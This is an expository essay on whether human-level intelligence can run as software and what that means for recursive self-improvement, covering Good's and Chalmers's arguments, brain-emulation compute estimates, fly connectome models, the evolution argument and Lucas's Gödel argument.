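# Whether human-level general intelligence is possible in software, and what follows for recursive self-improvement

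## What do "human-level", "in software" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements to AI increase the capacity to make further improvements. The classic argument for expecting it comes from a British statistician, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and then reasoned more or less like this:

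1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. The best machine that people could design was the ultraintelligent machine itself, so it can design something better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

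Good left step 4 unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied it 45 years later. Good said the machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make only if it were docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote him.

Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. Step 1 does not follow from the definition and depends on the feasibility premise, the claim that human-level AI can run as software on computers that people could build. Good said very little about the gap between a human-level machine and an ultraintelligent one. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making brains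 is easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence at double the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that this would happen in the twentieth century.

### How high is "human-level"?

Human-level AI is an artificial system that matches people across the general range of cognitive tasks, judged by what it does. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument, because he thinks systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly understood anything.

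The term "human-level" doesn't specify which humans. Chalmers uses three grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his version of Good's argument, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something that stops a system from using a capacity it has, such as disaster, unwillingness or a ban.

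*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets different thresholds. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task. The experts get ten years and the technology of 2010 to work on a single problem, and the superintelligence must finish in perhaps a tenth of that time. A system that equalled a human expert at everything would fall somewhere between the two, in a range the paper does not subdivide.

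Good's argument needs the most care in that range. An average adult can't design an AI system, and arguably one top expert can't design a leading one alone, because large teams build those. So software could match an average adult and satisfy Chalmers's definition of AI without directly supporting step 3.

Copying programs narrows the gap. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can duplicate a program perfectly, including everything in its memory, so one expert-level program can become as many experts as the available hardware can run. It is less clear whether many near-identical experts would make up a research community, and Genewein and colleagues consider the gains from grouping similar models an open research question.

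There is also no reason to expect a system to be equally capable at every task. Current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that reaches the human median on all tasks to be far above it on many of them. As a formal scale they use the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. The scale is continuous, and human level is not a special point on it.

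### What "in software" commits one to

A program is a finite list of instructions, each simple enough to follow without judgement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple machine that could follow such a list. A head moves along a paper tape, reading one symbol at a time and following a fixed table of rules. One rule might be that if the machine is in state 3 and reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square left and goes to state 7. Turing then showed that a single machine of this kind, called a universal machine, can read any other machine's rule table from its own tape and do exactly what that machine would have done. Ordinary computers are universal machines with limited memory, which is why the same laptop can play chess and run a payroll without being rewired.

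The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a definite step-by-step procedure. Nobody has proved it as a theorem, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that Turing, the logician Alonzo Church and others tried to define the idea precisely in very different ways, and all arrived at the same set of computable functions.

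The thesis concerns procedures, and a brain might do something other than follow one, so the thesis doesn't settle whether a computer could match a human mind. Applying it to the brain requires a stronger, physical version: that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Genewein and colleagues assume this version and describe it as a widely accepted conjecture. If it holds and the brain is a physical system, then some program can reproduce what a brain does.

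"In software" is a narrower claim than either Good or Chalmers made. Good wrote about a machine, which he pictured as a vast artificial neural network whose parts might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. Chalmers explicitly allows that AI need not be a computational system. If human thought depended on some physical process that no program can simulate, engineers might still build a device that uses the process, and that device might still design a better one. Good's argument would still hold, but the claim about software would be false, and the device could not be copied and edited as easily as software, which is what makes self-improvement look easy.

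### Four senses of "possible"

People who claim that human-level software is or isn't possible tend to conflate four questions: whether any program could do the job, whether it could finish in a reasonable time, whether anyone could afford it, and whether people could find it.

There are some well-defined tasks that no program can do. Turing proved, for example, that no program can inspect every other program and correctly report whether it will ever stop. Similarly, no program can fully implement AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI is incomputable, so programs can only approximate it. This rules out perfect general intelligence in software, but it isn't evidence against human-level intelligence, because people also fall far short of AIXI.

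A program can also exist in principle but take far too long to run. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the brute-force route to self-improvement, which is to consider every possible string of source code up to some length and pick one that provably improves on the current system. This method is guaranteed to find an improvement if one exists, but it is hopeless in practice because there are roughly 10^301 different strings of a thousand bits, about the length of a short text message.

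Cost is a softer limit because it can fall over time. Good estimated that $100 billion might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a brain, at $10 per artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than £100 million. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends in hardware and algorithms continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

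Finally, even if a program could exist, run fast and cost little, people might never find it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the bottleneck was software rather than hardware, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half. People can also find a program without understanding it, by using machine learning or artificial evolution to search for it.

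The feasibility premise is about computers that people could build, so it requires a program that is computable, runs in feasible time and is, loosely, affordable. Good's step 1 also requires that the program be discovered. The effect of an objection depends on which of these requirements it attacks. A proof that no program can do what a mind does would rule out human-level intelligence in software, whereas showing that human researchers can't find the program would leave open that they might build a weaker AI that can.

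### Grades of recursive self-improvement

The term RSI is less well defined than "human-level". In July 2026 researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that everyone uses it for feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, but that people disagree about what else it requires. Some writers count any such feedback, others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others require full autonomy. The METR researchers had just written a paper on the economics of RSI with seven other economists, and the group decided not to use RSI as a technical term in it.

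Treating recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree is more informative than treating it as a yes-or-no label. Yampolskiy requires that a system get better at improving itself, so self-improvement alone doesn't qualify. His example of what falls short is a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it stops improving. He also wouldn't count buying more memory as RSI, though he would count engineering a faster kind of memory.

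A language model can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that makes it an agent: its instructions, its tools, its stored notes and the code that runs it. The agent can edit all of this. If it writes a better tool for searching code, and that tool helps it write the next one faster, this is a modest kind of RSI, because one improvement helps produce another. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change, and people still have to train any better model.

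Suppose instead that the model chooses a design for a new model, assembles the data, runs the training, tests the result and then hands all of this work to the new model. The new model starts the next round better at whatever its training improved, perhaps including training models.

The tool-writing agent is in a partial loop, meaning RSI in which people still do at least one necessary step of AI research. Training the successor is a closed loop if AI does every step of designing and building it. An intelligence explosion is RSI that accelerates and makes AI far more capable than humans.

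Usage varies here too. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed whenever a system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review, so by their standard an agent could close the loop by improving its own tools, without training anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter definition, reserving "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In one future that Anthropic sketches, AI development is largely automated but people still choose research directions and judge results, which makes it a partial loop, though a very productive one.

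The word "self" leads some readers to picture only a single machine modifying its own code. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, calls this "hard" RSI. It also describes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, which is all that Good's argument requires.

The grades don't rank loops by speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research system, including its human researchers, as what improves, and examines how much of each gain returns as research productivity and how long that takes. A system with many people in it can return most of its gains if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently, while a highly autonomous one can return very little if its outputs keep failing evaluation. So a partial loop could improve faster than a closed one, and a closed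 loop's gains could even shrink to nothing, as in Yampolskiy's self-optimising program.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Two claims connect human-level software to RSI. The sufficiency claim is that if there is human-level software, RSI follows. The necessity claim is that RSI happens only if there is human-level software.

Good argued for sufficiency, and none of his five steps bears on necessity. Showing that human-level software is impossible would rule out the software route to his step 1, but it would not show that RSI is impossible in software. That conclusion needs necessity as an extra premise.

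The claim that human-level software is enough for recursive self-improvement is stronger for some grades of self-improvement than for others. It is hard to doubt that such software would bring about a partial loop, at least if "human-level" includes being of some use in a laboratory. A closed loop requires software that can replace the people who build AI, so whether human-level software is enough depends on whether "human-level" means matching an average adult, a top expert or a research community. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink from one generation to the next.

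An intelligence explosion in software requires human-level intelligence in software, by definition. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to intelligence far beyond human levels, with each generation of systems creating the next. If software can never reach human level, it can't get far beyond it, so no such explosion can happen in software.

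This concerns only where the process ends up, so it leaves open how capable a system must be to start it. In his original paper, Chalmers noted that a system far below human level could in principle start the process if it could improve itself or design better systems, though he found it far from obvious that such systems exist. Yampolskiy reports the opposite suspicion, that RSI requires "hyperhuman" ability even to start.

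It is harder to say whether a closed loop requires human-level general intelligence. By definition, its software has to match people at AI research, but it might still be poor at much else that people do. Definitions can't settle whether skill at AI research brings general ability with it, because that depends on how minds and programs work.

The definition sets no minimum capability for software in a partial loop, because people supply whatever the software lacks. A program that is good at one narrow job, such as laying out chips, can speed up the research that produces a better version of it. Genewein and colleagues think weak loops of this sort are arguably running already. It is an open question how far such a loop can go while people still have to fill the gaps, and whether it stalls without human-level software in it.

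## Why think software could match human intelligence?

The two main arguments that software could match human intelligence both start from the fact that human intelligence already exists. The emulation argument is that people could copy a human brain in software. The evolution argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too.

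### The emulation argument

Chalmers gives the emulation argument three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, meaning within centuries.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Whole brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, compare it to the software that lets a modern computer run programs written for an old one. Such software keeps track of the old machine's memory and processor but ignores the currents in its transistors. A brain emulator would likewise keep track of whatever in the brain matters for behaviour and update it from moment to moment. Its builders would have to know what the brain's parts are and how each one responds to its neighbours. The main attraction of the approach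 is that they wouldn't have to know why the brain as a whole is intelligent, which nobody knows.

When Chalmers calls the brain a machine, he means only that it is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ appear to. The main way to deny this is to hold that something nonphysical influences neurons. Even then, the emulation argument fails only if no program could imitate that influence. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

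Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so an emulation would be human-level AI nearly by definition, even if, as the philosopher John Searle objects, it might have no mind. A more practical worry is that a brain can't do much by itself. In *Introduction*, a summary of the replies a journal collected to Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) reports Francis Heylighen's view that a brain is inseparable from its environment. If he is right, an emulator has to simulate a body and some surroundings as well, which Sandberg and Bostrom expect to need little computing power compared with the brain. The emulation would also have to learn, because one that reproduced a few minutes of brain activity but couldn't form a memory would be useless in most human jobs.

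The most doubtful premise is that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so in the worst case the emulator could track the brain particle by particle.

### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

That claim is a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which the physicist David Deutsch made precise in 1985. Deutsch required the simulation to be perfect. He pointed out that Turing's machine doesn't meet this standard in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously, because a machine that writes symbols on a tape can't store an exact real number. He proposed a quantum computer instead. An ordinary computer can still calculate the probabilities of a quantum computer's outputs to any desired accuracy, but with the best general methods known, the work grows exponentially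 with the size of the system.

An approximate emulation of a brain ought to be good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in their starting state grow until two runs look nothing alike. So no emulation could follow a particular brain exactly for long. But brains are also noisy, and people think sensibly despite the noise. If the model's errors are smaller than the noise, the emulation will do something the original brain might just as well have done.

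Two observations support the thesis. Computers can approximate the known laws of physics, and nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine can't. But the physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses a quantum process that no algorithm can reproduce, and Awret reports that another of Chalmers's commentators, Arkady Plotnitsky, denies that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. The emulation argument needs only a weaker version of the thesis, because an emulator can leave out any uncomputable process inside neurons that makes no difference to what people do.

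Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking every molecule in a human brain in real time would take 10^43 FLOP/s. (FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a computer does each second.) No one could build a computer that fast with any foreseeable technology, so emulation is practical only if it can leave out most of that detail.

### How much detail does an emulation need?

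Whether whole brain emulation is possible depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour follows its own rules and hardly depends on the details underneath. For example, physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and decays without following individual atoms. In turbulent water, however, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a prediction that leaves out the small eddies goes wrong. If brains are like turbulence at every scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

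Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain. For most levels, they estimate the memory and processing required, and give two years by which $1 million might buy that processing. The earlier year assumes that prices keep falling as they had for supercomputers, and the later year assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Year at $1 million |
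|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and the state of its connections | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
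| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, an informal poll produced a rough consensus that emulation would need a model somewhere from level 4 to level 6, a range over which the required computing power rises by a factor of ten million. Two people thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence, because the participants were interested enough in brain emulation to attend a workshop about it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the level of detail required as a central unresolved issue that only experiments can settle.

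### How much computation would match a brain?

Software could match human intelligence without copying any particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. It would then fail as an emulation of the writer. It might still be as capable as the writer, which is all the feasibility premise requires.

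Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, accordingly estimated how much processing would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right program. The method he trusts most is to add up the cost of modelling the brain's own mechanisms. A simple version goes like this:

- A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 connections (synapses) each, which makes 10^15 synapses.
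- Neurons fire very roughly once a second on average, so about 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- If the computer spends one operation on each arriving spike, it needs 10^15 FLOP/s. If it spends 100, to capture more of what the synapse does, it needs 10^17.

If we instead assume 10^14 synapses and one spike every ten seconds, which are both defensible figures, the estimate drops to 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough.

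Carlsmith checked his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain in other ways. One was to take a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up from the computing power those systems use. He gives this method less weight, partly because it isn't clear what the visual cortex does. Another check uses physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Converting erased bits to FLOP/s takes further assumptions, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

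AI companies already have this much processing power. In 2024 xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and there are larger clusters now. Each H100 can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the cluster can do about 10^20. That is a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, and a hundred times what Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 model needs. Memory is a much tighter limit. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the cluster has 8,000 terabytes, almost exactly what one level 4 brain needs. The cluster could therefore do the arithmetic for a hundred such brains but hold only one in fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that memory, and the speed at which chips exchange data, now limit large brain simulations more than raw processing does.

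If emulation needs level 5, the same cluster would run a brain about a hundred times slower than real time. At level 6, simulating one second of thought would take more than a day, even if the model fitted in memory. A slow emulation would still be human-level in what it could eventually do, but it wouldn't be much help in a laboratory.

The table's forecasts also show how unreliable such dates are. By Carlsmith's figures, a good AI chip in 2020 supplied about 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000. At that price, the processing for level 4 would have cost about $100 million, a hundred times the optimistic trend's forecast for 2019.

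All of this concerns the computation needed to run a program that nobody has. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it. One well-known image classifier uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train.

### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

Hardware is not the main obstacle to emulating brains, or small animals would be easy to emulate by now. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the diagram, some with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm. But the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025) acknowledges that sceptics complain there is still no convincing digital worm.

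Progress on the fruit fly has been faster. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. Two maps published in 2026 also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published one in June, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents the other, of a male fly. The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, even though AI did much of the tracing.

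Even a very crude model can get a surprising amount out of such a map. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the simplest one, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires its own spike. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same settings. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, negative for inhibitory connections, multiplied by a single constant they found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

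This is some evidence for scale separation, at least in flies, because the model leaves out nearly everything about individual neurons and still gets a feeding reflex right. But the result may not carry over to people. Mineault points out that fly brains are much alike from one fly to the next and that their wiring drives their function, whereas learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex.

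The connectome also leaves out much that an emulation needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how the receiving neuron responds. Most connectomes contain little molecular information, so modellers often have to guess which chemical signals a neuron sends and receives. The models also mostly omit hormones and other substances that change how whole circuits behave, and they often omit the rules by which connections change with experience.

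In March 2026, the company Eon Systems used a model of the fly brain to control a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that this fly can't remember anything because it can't change its connections. After the male connectome came out in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the ones whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from the senses to the muscles. The fly in one rhythm game had trained too heavily on a single song and hardly used its eyes.

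Researchers can fill some of the gaps by combining the wiring with a guess about what a circuit is for. The Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes two examples involving the Janelia research campus in Virginia. In 2024 a team there and in Tübingen built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects in video. Its predictions of individual neurons' activity agreed with recordings from real flies. In November 2026 Janelia researchers presented a model that connects the nerve cord to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from its brain showed patterns similar to those in living flies.

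Researchers need activity recordings from whole brains to check such models properly, and those are harder to get than wiring maps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet records single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers also very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual. The best mammalian example comes from the MICrONS project, which in 2025 published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex along with recordings from tens of thousands of its neurons.

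A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and that human proofreading of the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. AI can reduce the proofreading cost. Recent projects on larval zebrafish have cut the cost of mapping to about $100 per neuron, from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost about $10 trillion.

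### The evolution argument

Evolution gives a second reason to think people could build human-level intelligence, even if nobody ever copies a brain. Chalmers argues that evolution produced it by mechanical, non-miraculous means, so people can probably do the same, and faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

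Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways to argue that engineers could produce intelligence because evolution did. The more literal one is that programmers could rerun evolution on a computer. They would start with simple simulated nervous systems, vary them at random, keep the ones that do best on tests of intelligence, and repeat.

To estimate the cost, Shulman and Bostrom count the neurons that evolution had to work with. There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To get through a billion years in one year, a computer has to simulate 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed. At 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple neuron, this comes to

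10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 FLOP/s.

That is 10^17 times the capacity of the xAI cluster. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, although the model that needs the least compute seems to give about 10^34 rather than 10^31. They conclude that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap.

However, a sensible programmer wouldn't repeat evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and mutations that had already proved lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste would save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they can't say whether it would save 5, 10 or 25. The project would be hopeless at the low end of that range and easy at the high end, so this version of the argument doesn't establish much about feasibility.

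The looser version of the evolution argument is that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard for engineers. This version doesn't need the computing estimate, but it does need a separate reason to trust in engineers' ingenuity. Someone who already had enough of that trust wouldn't need the evolution argument.

### Did evolution just get lucky?

Both versions assume that human intelligence was reasonably easy for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain that, because of an observation selection effect, the fact that it evolved on Earth might be no evidence at all about how hard it was. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and whoever evolved there would see that intelligence had evolved on their planet. They would see the same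 thing if it evolved on nearly every planet with life.

How serious the problem is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this wakes up and learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should they think it is that the coin landed heads?

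Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), they should reason as if they were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that existing is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. That makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before they look at the room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

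SIA practically removes the objection. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so under SIA our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. Many people find this suspicious because it reaches a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to there being infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that there are.

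With SSA the objection stands, so we need evidence that the selection effect can't explain. The effect guarantees that every step on the way to human intelligence happened at least once among our own ancestors, but not that any of them also happened in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. So getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals probably wasn't a fluke. This evidence doesn't show the same for nervous systems themselves, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once, or for the step from clever animals to people.

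Human intelligence also appeared early enough that it probably didn't depend on a long series of lucky accidents. Suppose evolution had to get through *n* steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t^n*. So of all the planets where intelligence appears before the habitable period *T* runs out, a fraction *(t/T)^n* will have it by time *t*. Life on Earth took about 4.5 billion years out of a possible 5.6 billion to produce people, so *t/T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% of the successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did, but with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would have.

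The evolution of intelligence may still have depended on a few steps, each of which could have been arbitrarily improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason why intelligence should take about as long to evolve as the sun lasts. If it usually took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet, so it probably usually takes much longer, and Earth was lucky.

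For AI, the most important question is which stages of evolution depended on luck. Engineers don't have to reinvent the cell, so a fluke at the origin of life would not make AI harder to build. In the same model, planets where intelligence evolves tend to have their hard steps spread out over time, so more than one is very unlikely to have fallen within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom take this as moderate support for the evolution argument. But even one hard step in that period would weaken the argument if it was the one that separates human intelligence from a chimpanzee's.

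### Possibility, date and cost

The emulation and evolution arguments are stronger together because they have different weak points. If human intelligence was a fluke, the evolution argument fails, but people could still copy the brain. If neurons are too intricate to scan or simulate, emulation fails, but engineers might find another design, just as they built aircraft without copying feathers. Neither argument shows that software could match human intelligence if thinking depends on something no program can reproduce. Without a reason to believe that it does, it is reasonable to conclude that human-level software is possible in principle.

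Neither argument supports a confident date. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that the hardware for human emulation should exist before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away. Both estimates depend on how much detail matters, which is unsettled, and on how many people work on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. The evolution argument gives no timetable, and its estimate of the computation required spans 13 orders of magnitude before any allowance for smarter search.

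A successful emulation might also be a poor starting point for recursive self-improvement because, as Chalmers notes, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent.

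## Does human thought contain something no program can have?

The case for human-level software fails if human thought depends on something that no program can reproduce. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that it does because, for any given program, people can recognise mathematical truths that the program must miss. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a program could behave just like a person and still not have a mind. Only the first argument threatens the feasibility premise, because the premise is about behaviour.

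### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a computer can check whether a derivation follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some truth of arithmetic unproved. The proof goes roughly like this:

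1. Assign a number to every statement and every proof in the system. Whether a certain proof establishes a certain statement is now a question about two numbers, so statements of arithmetic can describe the system's own proofs.
2. Construct a statement G that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.
3. Suppose the system proves G. Then a proof of G exists, and the system is strong enough to confirm that it does. So the system also proves the negation of G, and is inconsistent.
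4. So if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which means that G is true.

The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, and by step 3 it would be inconsistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Both theorems apply to computers, because whatever a theorem-proving program can prove is also what some formal system can prove.

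### Can people see what a program can't?

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind:

1. Suppose some program can prove everything that a human mathematician can.
2. The program corresponds to a formal system, so it has a Gödel sentence G.
3. If the program is consistent, it can't prove G.
4. The mathematician can see that the program is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
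5. So the mathematician can establish something that the program can't, which contradicts step 1.

Programmers could add G as an axiom, but the enlarged program would have a new Gödel sentence. Even if they added a rule that generates such axioms forever, the theorem would still apply to the new program. Lucas describes a game in which an opponent must name one specific program, and Lucas then finds a truth that program can't prove. He claims that no single program can do everything a mind can, not that he can beat all programs at once.

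Step 4 assumes that human reasoning is consistent and that people know it is. Gödel showed only that G is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the program is consistent. But by assumption the program can prove whatever the mathematician can, so if human mathematics contained a contradiction, the program would contain it as well.

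The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove G along with every other statement. Lucas replied that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove any statement. He also thought that people must assume their own consistency to think at all.

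I don't think either reply establishes the consistency Lucas needs. A policy of withdrawing contradictions doesn't show that none remain, and having to assume something doesn't make it true. Lucas himself points out that naive set theory, though deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, turned out to be inconsistent. A program can also withdraw its mistakes, and Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, notes that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs that can retract what they have proved.

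People seem to have similar blind spots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula," which everyone except Lucas can consistently agree with.

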